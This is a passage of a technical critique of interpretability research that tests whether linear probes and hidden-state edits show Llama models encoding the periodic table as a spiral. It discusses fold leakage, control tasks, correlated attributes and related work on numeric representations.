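The preprint has a simpler version of the experiment, with group as the only target. Lei and Cooper found that prompts about atomic number gave about the same R² as prompts about group in the early and middle layers. In the later layers, R² for the atomic number prompts dropped considerably. They suggest that the model doesn't activate knowledge it doesn't need to predict the next token.

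The next token would easily explain the late drop. After "Mg's atomic number is", the last hidden state has to produce "12", and atomic number has a correlation of only −0.04 with group, so it is almost no help to a linear probe for group. Information about group may still be in the hidden state in a form that such a probe can't use. When the probe reads the element's own token, the model isn't about to produce a competing number, which would explain why that condition overtakes the prompts about another attribute.

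The result at half depth is harder to interpret. Lei and Cooper suggest that naming one attribute brings up related ones because the model's representations of them overlap. But the two conditions also use different tokens, the last token in one and the element's token in the other. In the middle layers, attention may copy a general description of the element to the end of the prompt, much as Mistral-7B moved numbers there in Zhu and colleagues' addition problems.

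The element's token may also give the probe less varied data. Because a token can't attend to later ones, the hidden state at "Mg" is identical in all templates that begin the same way, such as "Mg's atomic number is" and "Mg's group is". Having fewer distinct examples could lower R² even if the model has recalled the same information.

A better comparison would use the last token of a prompt unrelated to the periodic table, such as "Mg's price is". If magnesium's group could be read just as well from that token, its presence would reflect general information about magnesium. A weaker result there would strengthen the case for links between the attributes.

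### Linear maps from one attribute to another

Lei and Cooper also looked for such links directly. They took one fixed sentence, "In the periodic table, the [attribute] of [element] is", and reduced each last hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B to its 20 main directions. At every layer they then fitted a linear map that predicts an element's hidden state for one attribute from its hidden state for another:

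$$h_{\text{group}} \approx M\,h_{\text{number}} + c$$

Here $M$ is a matrix of weights and $c$ a constant vector. With a single sentence, each element has only one hidden state per attribute, so the map is tested on elements that were not used to fit it, which removes one concern about the other probes. The map is still large for the amount of data, since each of its 20 outputs has 21 weights to fit from about forty elements.

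R² started high, dropped, rose to a peak in the middle layers and dropped again towards the end. Lei and Cooper warn against drawing conclusions from the early values, because the two sentences share nearly all their words and so have similar hidden states before the model has processed their meaning. They interpret the middle peak as a real connection between attributes, and use it to explain why naming another attribute helped in those layers.

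Their warning about the early layers also applies to the middle ones. If the last hidden state contained only a code for the element, identical for every attribute, and nothing about its group or atomic number, a map that copied the code unchanged would predict one hidden state from the other with an R² of 1. In the plots, hidden states in the middle layers do cluster strongly by element. The peak might therefore reflect only that both sentences are about the same element, such as magnesium. The later decline would follow as the model prepares different answers, 12 for magnesium's atomic number and 2 for its group.

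As another measure of overlap, Lei and Cooper compared the weights of probes for different attributes. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Across the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity changed in nearly the same way as the maps. It started high, dipped, rose in the middle layers and dropped at the end. Random vectors of about the same length almost always have a similarity between −0.036 and 0.036, so Lei and Cooper treated values outside that range as meaningful.

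That band is too narrow for probes. The weights of a linear support vector regression are a combination of the hidden states it was trained on, so 550 hidden states confine them to at most 550 dimensions out of more than 8,000. For random vectors within the same 550 dimensions, the band would be about ±0.14, and wider if the hidden states varied mainly in a few directions. The values of some attributes also rise and fall together, which would produce similar weights for a reason unrelated to the model. Probes trained on shuffled attribute values would give a fairer baseline by accounting for the limited dimensions, but they would not account for the correlations between attributes.

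## What probes trained on fifty elements can show

For each attribute, Lei and Cooper had hidden states from 550 prompts, but these covered only fifty elements. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 weights, so it can fit any fifty values perfectly, as Cacioli's magnitude probe did with his 26 numbers. The meaning of its test scores depends on how Lei and Cooper divided the prompts into folds.

### Phrasings of one element on both sides of a split

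Each of the five test folds holds 110 prompts. If the prompts are shuffled before they are split, "Mg's atomic number is" may be in the test fold while about eight of the ten other phrasings for magnesium are in the training data. All 11 phrasings have similar hidden states in the middle layers, so the probe could predict magnesium's atomic number from this similarity, even if the hidden states don't encode atomic number on a scale shared across elements. Keeping all 11 phrasings of an element in the same fold prevents this leakage, because the probe is then never tested on an element it was trained on.

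In the article, Lei and Cooper report using five-fold cross-validation and a random baseline but don't describe how they made either, and the preprint gives no more detail about the folds. Readers therefore can't tell from either version whether they ever tested the probes on elements left out of training. Their public code should show how they made the folds.

The reported accuracies give two conflicting clues about whether the folds split whole elements or phrasings. In the final layers, the probes classified elements by group with an accuracy of about 1.0. Groups 3 to 12 have only two members each among the first fifty elements. If whole elements were assigned to folds at random, both members of a group would sometimes land in the same test fold, leaving no examples of that group in the training data. This would affect about four of the fifty elements on average and limit accuracy to about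 0.92. The reported accuracy is higher, which suggests that the folds split phrasings, although a lucky assignment or generous rounding could also explain it.

Group accuracy was only about 0.6 in the middle layers, and below 0.4 for Llama 2 7B, which suggests that the probes could not look elements up. Hidden states in the middle layers cluster so clearly by element that a probe that could look them up should have been much more accurate. But a strong penalty on the weights can stop a probe from separating those clusters. Hidden states usually have larger norms in deeper layers, so the same penalty would restrict the probe less in the final layers.

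The number of elements also limits the precision of any score. If a probe gets all phrasings of an element right or all of them wrong, an accuracy of 0.6 comes from fifty independent results and has a margin of error of about 0.14. Treating the 550 prompts as independent would give a margin of 0.04.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

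$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

The table shows their results in per cent. In the last two rows, they restricted the probes to ten intermediate dimensions.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
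| Neural network, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The two unrestricted probes did equally well on parts of speech, but the neural network also learned nearly all the random tags. Even the linear probe learned 71.2 per cent of them.

Hewitt and Liang also showed that memorising can distort comparisons between layers. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Similarly, if the folds leak, R² in Lei and Cooper's curves may rise towards the middle layers partly because the element becomes easier to recognise at the end of the prompt.

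In a review of the method, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to design for whole sentences. Atomic number is a property of a single word, even when the probe reads it at the end of a prompt, so a control for elements is easy to build. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a two-step recipe that we can adapt:

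1. Shuffle the fifty atomic numbers among the elements, so that magnesium might get 37 and tin 4.
2. Give all 11 phrasings of an element its new number, then train and test the same probe with the same folds.

This control measures different things depending on how the elements are split into folds. Suppose one model gives each element its own direction and stores nothing else about it, and a second does the same but adds a strong coordinate that rises with atomic number. The table gives the R² of a lightly regularized probe on each model.

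| What the model stores | Values to predict | Phrasings mixed across folds | Whole elements held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity only | True | about 1 | about −0.05 |
| Identity only | Shuffled | about 1 | about −0.05 |
| Identity and a scale | True | about 1 | close to 1 |
| Identity and a scale | Shuffled | about 1 | below 0 |

With mixed phrasings, selectivity is about 0 for both models, even though one of them has a scale, so low selectivity doesn't show that the scale is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats low selectivity as leaving the cause of the probe's success undecided.

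When whole elements are held out, the control has to fail, because nothing in the training data indicates which random number an unseen element received. Hewitt and Liang note the same limit for words that don't occur in training. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks partly because the best possible model for such a task memorises the words it has seen and guesses the most frequent tag for the rest.

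But the control is still useful with held-out elements, because repeating the shuffle a thousand times shows how high R² can get by chance. The spread of those chance scores matters when there are only fifty elements. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its results with two kinds of random control and scales each comparison by that control's spread, because the two controls differed more in spread than in average.

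*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what a high control score means. Its probe reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a model's hidden states can't contain the information needed to predict random labels. This assumption fails for elements. A hidden state that produces "12" after "The atomic number of Mg is" has to distinguish magnesium from the other elements, and a probe needs only that distinction to learn a random number assigned to each element.

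Lei and Cooper's random baseline may not test whether a probe is only looking up a value for each element. If they drew a new random value for every prompt rather than for every element, the 11 phrasings of magnesium would have 11 unrelated values, and the probe would have no single value to look up. In the identity-only model, such a baseline would score about −0.11 even with mixed phrasings, while the probe for the true values would score 1. This large gap would wrongly suggest that the model has a scale.

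An untrained network would make a better check. Belinkov reports that several studies trained probes on randomised versions of their models and still recovered a good deal of information. A Llama model with random weights encodes no chemistry, but it still gives "Mg" and "Al" different vectors. If a probe predicted atomic number from its hidden states with a high R², information would almost certainly be leaking between the folds.

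### Atomic mass follows atomic number

Even with perfect folds, a probe for one attribute may be reading another. The clearest case is atomic mass, which increases almost in proportion to atomic number. The table shows 11 elements spread over Lei and Cooper's range, with the masses predicted by the best straight line:

$$\text{mass} \approx 2.383 \times \text{atomic number} - 3.89$$

| Element | Atomic number | Atomic mass | Mass from the line | Difference |
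|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 1 | 1.01 | −1.51 | +2.51 |
| Carbon | 6 | 12.01 | 10.41 | +1.60 |
| Neon | 10 | 20.18 | 19.94 | +0.24 |
| Phosphorus | 15 | 30.97 | 31.86 | −0.88 |
| Calcium | 20 | 40.08 | 43.77 | −3.69 |
| Manganese | 25 | 54.94 | 55.69 | −0.75 |
| Zinc | 30 | 65.38 | 67.60 | −2.22 |
| Bromine | 35 | 79.90 | 79.52 | +0.39 |
| Zirconium | 40 | 91.22 | 91.43 | −0.21 |
| Rhodium | 45 | 102.91 | 103.35 | −0.44 |
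| Tin | 50 | 118.71 | 115.26 | +3.45 |

The line that predicts mass from atomic number gives hydrogen a negative mass, but its R² is still 0.997. A mass probe could therefore reach an R² of 0.997 on a model that stored atomic number and nothing about mass. Lei and Cooper's results for mass thus add almost no evidence beyond their results for atomic number.

To test for separate knowledge of mass, we can train a probe on what the line leaves over:

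$$r_i = m_i - (\alpha Z_i + \beta)$$

where $m_i$ is the mass of element $i$ and $Z_i$ its atomic number. The line has to be fitted to the training elements only, because otherwise information about the test elements would leak into the target. A probe that predicts $r$ for unseen elements better than it predicts shuffled values of $r$ has found something that a straight line through atomic number misses.

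The probe could still be predicting $r$ from atomic number. The differences in the table are positive for the lightest elements, mostly negative in the middle and large again for tin, so a curve would fit better than a line. If the model stored a curved function of atomic number, that could help the probe predict $r$ even if it stored no masses. It would be safer to subtract a smooth curve before training the probe. The remaining irregularities include argon being heavier than potassium and cobalt being heavier than nickel, although argon and cobalt each come one place earlier in the periodic table.

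Such a test needs a very accurate probe. The typical difference in the table is 1.9 units of mass, but a mass probe with an R² of 0.98 would typically be off by about 5. A score at that level therefore cannot show whether a model encodes masses separately.

### Period and electronegativity

Period also rises with atomic number. Across the first fifty elements, a linear fit on atomic number predicts period with an R² of 0.89. A classifier whose scores for the five periods are trained together can classify every element correctly from a single coordinate for atomic number, because each period is one unbroken stretch of atomic numbers. Group doesn't track atomic number in this way, since the same groups recur in each period.

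Conversely, a probe that used only each element's period, and predicted the average atomic number for that period, would have an R² of 0.92. It would give the same answer for potassium and krypton, which are 17 places apart. A high R² for atomic number is therefore compatible with a model that only sorts elements by period.

Electronegativity is less predictable, but it generally rises from left to right and falls from top to bottom. Helium, neon and argon have no standard value on the Pauling scale. For the other 47 elements, the best linear formula is

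$$\text{electronegativity} \approx 1.62 + 0.095 \times \text{group} - 0.15 \times \text{period}$$

The formula that predicts electronegativity from group and period has an R² of 0.69, so a probe has to do better than that to be evidence that a model encodes anything more than group and period. Fluorine would be a good test case, because the formula predicts 2.94 and the true value is 3.98.

How much variation in electronegativity remains after removing group and period depends on the formula used to remove them. Giving each group and period its own adjustable weight improves the fit and leaves less unexplained. A formula with a separate value for every combination of group and period would leave nothing, because no two of the first fifty elements share both. Anyone who claims that a model encodes electronegativity separately should therefore state which formula the probe outperformed.

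### Is the probe reading the coming answer?

A probe for atomic number may also be detecting the answer token the model is about to produce. We can't rule this out in the final layers, since the vectors for the tokens "1" to "50" predict their values with an R² of 0.98. For earlier layers, Lei and Cooper help to test it by using prompts about other attributes and by probing at the element's own token.

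When the prompt asks for magnesium's atomic number and the probe predicts its group, the next token is "12" and the correct prediction is 2. The probe can't infer the group from the value of the answer, because atomic number and group are almost uncorrelated. But "12" identifies magnesium as well as "Mg" does. With leaky folds, a probe could learn that the vector for "12" goes with group 2 and apply this to other phrasings.

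The reverse test, which reads atomic number from prompts about group, is stronger. After "Mg's group is", the next token is "2", which is also the answer for beryllium, calcium and strontium. A predictor given only the group could reach an R² of at most 0.32 for atomic number, even if it used the average atomic number of every group. A higher score would show that the hidden state contains more than the answer. Lei and Cooper used the weaker test, reading group from prompts about atomic number, in the experiment that their preprint describes in most detail.

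A simple control could train probes to predict group, period and electronegativity from the vectors for the tokens "1" to "50", with some numbers held out. This would show how well each attribute can be predicted from the upcoming answer alone. Only scores above that level would need another explanation.

Lei and Cooper also found attribute information in the hidden state at "Mg" before any attribute appears in the prompt. The answer-token explanation doesn't apply there, because the model isn't about to output a number. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend entirely on the upcoming answer.

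But leakage could inflate the scores most in this condition. Prompts that begin with "Mg's" all have the same hidden state at "Mg", so if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the test data contain exact copies of training data. This condition gave the best scores in the early layers, as we would expect if the probe were acting as a lookup table, but the time information takes to reach the end of the prompt would also explain this result.

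### Holding out elements, periods and groups

Three ways of splitting the data would distinguish between most of these explanations. The table shows how a probe for atomic number should perform if the model stores only each element's identity, stores separate labels for period and group, or stores a scale.

| What the model stores | Unseen elements | Unseen period | Unseen group |
|---|---|---|---|
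| Identity only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Labels for period and group | Roughly right | Right order, wrong level | Right period, wrong place in it |
| A scale of atomic number | Right | Right | Right |

Holding out one element at a time is the minimum test, since the probe can't simply look up a memorised value for that element. But it can't distinguish a model that encodes a property on a numerical scale from one that encodes only a set of labels, such as period and group. If aluminium is held out, the probe can still learn about period 3 from silicon and about group 13 from gallium.

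Holding out a whole period is equivalent to holding out a country, as Gurnee and Tegmark did. As in the toy model of six elements, a probe that relies on labels can still put sodium, aluminium and chlorine in the right order, but at the wrong level. The average prediction for the period is therefore more informative than the correlation within it. Periods 3 and 4 are the best to hold out, because the training data then include both lighter and heavier elements. A failure on period 5 would be harder to interpret, because a probe trained on elements 1 to 36 has to extrapolate to elements 37 to 50, and a curved scale could also make it fail.

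If the probe were tested on a group left out of training, the overall R² for atomic number would be misleading, because knowing only an element's period is enough to score about 0.92. It would be better to compare each prediction with the average atomic number for the element's period.

Leaving a whole group out of training is most useful when the probe predicts group number. Suppose all four members of group 13 are left out. If the model stores groups on a scale, training on groups 12 and 14 should be enough for the probe to place group 13 between them, but if it stores groups as unordered labels, nothing in the training data would lead the probe to predict a value near 13.

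Boron and aluminium are especially informative in this test. Aluminium's neighbours in atomic number are magnesium, in group 2, and silicon, in group 14, so a probe that averaged over neighbours would predict group 8, while one that used a scale for group would predict 13. The same is true for boron. Gallium can't separate the two explanations, because its neighbours are in groups 12 and 14, which also average 13.

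All these tests would benefit from more elements. Lei and Cooper stopped at fifty for every model, but they could have used a longer list for the larger models and kept only the elements that each model answered correctly. Completing period 5 and adding period 6 would bring in up to 36 more elements. Tests of group number would gain fewer, because most of the lanthanides, a series of 15 metals in period 6, have no group number.

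## Changing an element's attribute by editing its hidden state

A probe tests only whether information can be read from a hidden state, however carefully researchers split their data. To test whether Llama 3.1 70B can use an element's coordinates, Lei and Cooper left one element out, computed a hidden state for it from its place in the periodic table, and inserted that state into the model. If the model then gives the missing element's atomic number, its later layers can at least use the computed state. This experiment is the main basis for their claim that the model arranges the elements in a spiral.

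### Building a hidden state for magnesium

The idea comes from periodic tables drawn as spirals, in which atomic number rises along the curve and similar elements line up from one turn to the next. Lei and Cooper's best-scoring spiral gives each element three coordinates:

$$f = (r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta,\ r), \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi g}{18}$$

Here $r$ is the atomic number and $g$ the group. Each group is 20 degrees further round than the one before, and the spiral widens as it rises, as if wound around a cone. Magnesium has atomic number 12 and is in group 2, so its angle is 40 degrees and its coordinates are

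$$(12\cos 40°,\ 12\sin 40°,\ 12) \approx (9.2,\ 7.7,\ 12)$$

| Element | Group | Coordinates | Distance from magnesium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beryllium | 2 | (3.1, 2.6, 4) | 11.3 |
| Sodium | 1 | (10.3, 3.8, 11) | 4.2 |
| Magnesium | 2 | (9.2, 7.7, 12) | 0 |
| Aluminium | 13 | (−2.3, −12.8, 13) | 23.5 |
| Calcium | 2 | (15.3, 12.9, 20) | 11.3 |

The procedure for magnesium has five steps:

1. Save the hidden state of every element at layer 20.
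2. Use PCA to reduce each hidden state from 8,192 numbers to 30. Call the result $x$.
3. Fit a linear map from the other 49 elements to their coordinates, so that $Wx_i + b \approx f_i$.
4. Take the average $\bar{x}$ of those 49 elements, which the map places at $z = W\bar{x} + b$, and move it until the map reads magnesium's coordinates $f_0$:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \bar{x} + W^{+}(f_0 - z)$$

5. Convert $\hat{x}_0$ back to 8,192 numbers, put it in place of the last token's hidden state at layer 20, and let the model finish its answer.

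$W^{+}$, the pseudo-inverse of $W$, gives the smallest change in the 30 components that produces the required change in the reading. For the third coordinate, the reading must fall from 25.8, the average atomic number of the other elements, to 12.

The fit in step 3 is weak evidence by itself. The regression for each coordinate fits 31 weights to 49 elements, so it would explain over 60 per cent of the variance even if the atomic numbers were shuffled. The new hidden state is also constructed to give the right reading, so the only real test is the model's answer.

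The test prompt is "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element", and Lei and Cooper don't make clear whether "element" is that literal word or a placeholder for a name such as "Mg". If it is a placeholder, the layers below 20 still process magnesium's name, and any tokens the model writes before the number could attend to those unedited states. That would also have helped a control with shuffled atomic numbers, though, which did no better than guessing.

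The error also depends on which layer is edited. In Lei and Cooper's preprint, it falls through the early layers, levels off by layer 20 and rises sharply after layer 30, where the model starts to produce words instead of numbers. They suggest that by then the other tokens have already determined much of the output. They chose layer 20 after seeing how well the edits worked at each layer, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

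### Ten versions of the experiment

Lei and Cooper repeated the procedure with other geometries and three controls, and they list the scores in an appendix to the preprint. In the table, $p$ is the period, and "within 2" is the share of answers at most 2 away from the true atomic number. R² and the correlation also compare the answers with the true numbers.

| Geometry | Coordinates | Within 2 | R² | Correlation |
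|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral on a cone | $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta, r)$ | 72% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Spiral of constant width | $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, r)$ | 70% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Widening circle and period | $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta, p)$ | 62% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Circle and period | $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, p)$ | 60% | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Atomic number, group, period | $(r, g, p)$ | 48% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
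| Flat spiral | $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta)$ | 40% | −0.14 | 0.15 |
| Atomic number alone | $r$ | 38% | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| *Control:* shuffled angles | $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, r)$ | 20% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| *Control:* shuffled atomic numbers | $r$ | 10% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| *Control:* plain numbers 1 to 50 | $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta, r)$ | 48% | −0.49 | 0.72 |

With fifty elements, each one counts for 2 percentage points, so the two spirals' scores differ by a single element. A score near 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points.

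A random guess between 1 and 50 would be within 2 of the truth 9.8 per cent of the time, and always answering "25" would score 10 per cent. Both spirals score far above that, so Llama can evidently turn a hidden state it didn't compute into roughly the right atomic number.

### What a tolerance of 2 allows

Simply copying a neighbouring element's hidden state might score even higher. If Lei and Cooper had replaced magnesium's hidden state with sodium's, the model would presumably have answered 11, which counts as correct because it is within 2 of magnesium's atomic number, 12. Every element has a neighbour one place away, so this edit could succeed for almost all fifty. An answer can therefore count as correct when the state computed from the spiral only resembles that of an element with a nearby atomic number, even if the spiral captures nothing specific to magnesium.

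Blending elements from the same group might also work. On the conical spiral, all members of a group lie on one straight line from the origin, and magnesium is exactly halfway between beryllium and calcium. If the map fits those two elements well, the average of their hidden states would give the same reading as the state computed for magnesium. It would still be interesting if Llama treated the average as magnesium, but that would show only that hidden states blend sensibly within a group, not that the fifty elements form a spiral. Lei and Cooper didn't try either kind of interpolation. Leaving out a whole period or group would have made interpolation less likely to succeed.

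The best geometry also depends on the score. Atomic number alone has the highest R² and correlation of all ten versions, but a smaller share of elements within 2 than either spiral. We can estimate the size of the larger misses by combining R² with the share within 2. With atomic number alone, 31 elements fell outside the tolerance, with a root-mean-square miss of about 6. With the conical spiral, only 14 did, but their miss was 11 or 12.

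Lei and Cooper defend the threshold by noting that the vectors for the number tokens are unevenly spaced, so an answer off by 30 isn't necessarily a worse error inside the model than one off by 11. This is a fair reason to distrust R² here, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 2. They also don't report in the appendix what share of answers were exactly correct, a figure that would have excluded answers copied from a neighbour.

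### How much the spiral adds to a line

The conical spiral brought 36 elements within the tolerance and atomic number alone brought 19, a gap too large to be chance. But the spiral specifies three coordinates instead of one, and a hidden state rebuilt from three numbers will usually be closer to the original whatever the geometry. Kantamneni and Tegmark avoided this problem by comparing their number helix with a polynomial that had the same number of terms.

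The toy model from the start, which stores only three yes-or-no facts about each of six elements, shows what effect the extra coordinates can have. We leave out aluminium, whose true state is (1, 1, 0), and apply Lei and Cooper's procedure without the PCA step. The other five elements have an average state of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

| Geometry | Computed state | After the look-up rounds it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
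| Atomic number alone | (0.71, 0.28, 0.63) | (1, 0, 1), chlorine | 17 |
| Spiral of constant width | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0), aluminium | 13 |

The edit using the line misses the target by four, while the edit using the spiral hits it exactly, even though the toy model contains no spiral and no atomic numbers. The spiral edit works because three coordinates are enough to determine all three facts. With only one coordinate, the procedure also changes facts that should have stayed the same. An edit that assumes a particular geometry can therefore succeed even when the model doesn't have that geometry.

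Llama's results are consistent with this explanation. The geometry with only a circle of groups and a period has no coordinate for atomic number, yet 60 per cent of its answers were within 2 of the correct value. Group and period together identify the element, so the model can work out the atomic number from them. Replacing the period with the true atomic number raised the score by 10 percentage points, but that is only five elements and could be due to chance.

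The experiment also couldn't determine the proportions of a spiral if there were one. If we tilted the spiral or stretched it to ten times its height, the fitted map would compensate, and the procedure would insert the same hidden states. The cone and the cylinder remain different shapes after stretching, but a difference of one element is too small to tell them apart.

There is better evidence that the groups lie on a circle of some kind. The geometry that uses atomic number, group and period as plain numbers has three coordinates, as the spirals do, but it scored 48 per cent while they scored 70 and 72. A circle keeps neon next to sodium, which a plain group number does not.

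The control with shuffled angles scored only 20 per cent, much worse than the 38 per cent scored with no angle at all. A random angle makes the procedure push the hidden state in meaningless directions, which probably disturbs the answer. The fall from 70 to 20 per cent therefore combines the loss of useful information with the harm from this push, so it is not stronger support than the fall to 38 per cent.

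For the last control, Lei and Cooper replaced the elements with the numbers 1 to 50, using a prompt like "In the numbers, the Arabic numeral for" followed by the number. They describe the result as poor and conclude that the spiral reflects knowledge of the periodic table and not just numerical order. R² was negative, but on the score they prefer, plain numbers on the spiral reached 48 per cent, more than the 38 per cent that elements reached with atomic number alone. Their conclusion depends on how much the spiral improves the score. It raised the score for elements to 72 per cent, but the appendix has no result for plain numbers on a line, so we can't tell whether the spiral helped there too.

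Lei and Cooper also contrast their spiral's period of 18 with the periods of the number helix, but none of their ten versions has a circle with another period. In 47 of the 49 pairs of consecutive elements, the two elements are adjacent on the circle of groups, so the spiral is close to a smooth curve through the elements in order. A circle that took 12 or 25 elements to complete might have worked as well. Trying several periods would be the most direct test of whether 18 is special.

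### Pushing a birth year up and down

Lei and Cooper replaced a hidden state with one built for the correct answer. Editing magnesium's own state to raise its atomic number would have been closer to changing an attribute. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) ran that kind of experiment on people and places.

They picked six properties from the database Wikidata: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they asked four models about 1,000 well-known people or places, with questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They saved the hidden state at the last token of the name, about 30 per cent of the way through the layers. They then fitted directions by partial least squares (PLS), using the model's own answers as the target instead of the true values, so that its factual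 mistakes would not distort the fit. Lei and Cooper could have kept the heavier elements by also using the model's answers as the target.

In Llama 2 13B, seven directions together predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. Probes trained on shuffled answers did not reach a comparable fit. To test whether the model uses such directions, Heinzerling and Inui added multiples of a single direction to the hidden states of 100 people or places held out from the fitting. They edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the name, and scaled the edits so that strengths of 1 and −1 roughly matched the extremes in the training data. The table shows the model's answers for Popper, who was born in 1902.

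| Size of push | First direction | Fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| +0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| +0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| +1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

PLS ranks the first direction highest because it varies most with the answers, but the fifth gives more orderly edits. The rank correlation between the size of the push and the year is 0.98 for the fifth direction and 0.91 for the first. The best direction for reading a value was therefore not the best for changing it, which is consistent with Yao and colleagues' argument about the two kinds of direction.

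Pushing the hidden state further along the direction keeps raising the model's answer, but by amounts that can vary. Heinzerling and Inui call such a representation monotonic. The German town of Zittau is an extreme case. The model puts its population at 40,000, and the first small push raised this to 10 million. Stronger pushes produced 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, which Heinzerling and Inui connect with the populations of China and the Earth. A push can evidently steer the model towards numbers that are common in text instead of plausible populations for a town.

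Across the 100 test cases, the properties that were easiest to read were not always the easiest to edit. These are the figures for Llama 2 13B:

| Property | R² of the readout | Rank correlation of push and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Heinzerling and Inui suggest that longitude and population are harder to edit because the models encode them less well. Elevation doesn't fit this explanation, since its readout is by far the worst but its edits are among the most orderly. A direction that meant only "larger number" would explain elevation better. It could raise the answer in every case without containing much information about how high a particular place is.

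The side effects support that possibility, because pushing along the direction for one property also changed the answers about others. In Llama 2 13B, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the rest. In the 7B model the two were closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Some side effects are reasonable, since a person born fifty years later should also die later, but pushing along a birth-year direction should not change the answer about a town's population. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the smaller model relies mostly on a shared scale from small to large, while the larger one also has directions for particular properties. They report no pushes along random directions, so the side effects are the closest available baseline.

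These experiments give stronger evidence than Lei and Cooper's that the model uses the information it encodes, because the push changes an existing answer in a chosen direction, on many more test cases. The push still controls the answer only crudely. A rank correlation of 0.84 means that stronger pushes usually give later years, but it doesn't mean that a push can set Popper's birth year to a chosen value such as 1915.

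Both studies found that edits at the name's token work best in fairly early layers. In a search on Llama 2 7B, birth-year edits worked best between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through the layers, and Lei and Cooper's layer 20 is a quarter of the way through Llama 3.1 70B. But the hidden states at the end of the prompt clustered most clearly by element at layer 50, so a probe's best layer is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

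Heinzerling and Inui left open whether a model also uses these directions to decide who was born earlier. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, by El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, tested this with prompts such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and edits for birth year, death year and latitude. They concluded that language models compare numeric properties in linear subspaces. They also predicted the model's "Yes" or "No" from five PLS directions at the last token, but this adds little evidence because the model is about to output that word.

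For elements, a comparable experiment would move magnesium's own hidden state to aluminium's position on the spiral, then ask the model for the element's atomic number, group and period. The atomic number should rise from 12 to 13, the group should change from 2 to 13, and the period should stay at 3. Lei and Cooper asked only for the atomic number, which a general push towards larger numbers could also raise. Such a push would be unlikely to produce all three results.

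## How much fixed word vectors already reveal

Magnesium and calcium may have similar hidden states simply because people write about them in similar words. Both occur near "carbonate", "mineral" and "supplement", just as neon and krypton occur near "inert" and "lamp". A static word vector records only such associations and stays the same in every sentence. If a linear probe can recover an element's group or atomic number from static vectors, recovering them from Llama's hidden states doesn't show that the model has built anything like a periodic table.

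### From shared words to numbers

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, describe what methods such as word2vec store. For every pair of words $i$ and $j$, the method in effect estimates

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often the two words occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are how often each occurs at all. If each word makes up one in 10,000 words of text, chance alone would pair them once in 100 million. If they occur together ten times as often as that, the value is log 10, or about 2.3. The method then compresses each word's long row of values into a few hundred numbers, and words with similar rows get similar vectors.

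A probe can turn the resulting clusters into numbers. Suppose the vectors encode only each element's chemical family. If we train a probe to predict group number using fluorine and chlorine, it learns to answer 17 for any element in their cluster. It then gets bromine right too, even if bromine's group number appears nowhere in the text used to train the vectors.

We can estimate how well this would work for Lei and Cooper's fifty elements. The table groups them into eight families (alkali metals, alkaline earth metals, transition metals, other metals, metalloids, halogens, noble gases and the remaining non-metals) and lists the family average as the prediction for each element.

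| | R² for group | R² for atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole family | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Average of the other members only | 0.74 | 0.06 |

The second row is the fair test because the probe predicts each element without having been trained on it. If the vectors only clustered elements by family, the probe would predict group fairly well but atomic number almost not at all. Predicting atomic number for unseen elements also requires some information about the order of elements within each family.

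Word vectors can contain an order too. Karkada and colleagues consider words that lie along a scale, such as years, and assume that how often two of them occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them. They prove that the main directions of the word vectors then follow waves along the scale, with the slowest wave first. On a scale with two ends, the slowest wave can cover just half a cycle, rising from one end to the other. This half of a sine curve is nearly straight, so a probe that used only this wave would predict a word's position with an R² of about 0.99.

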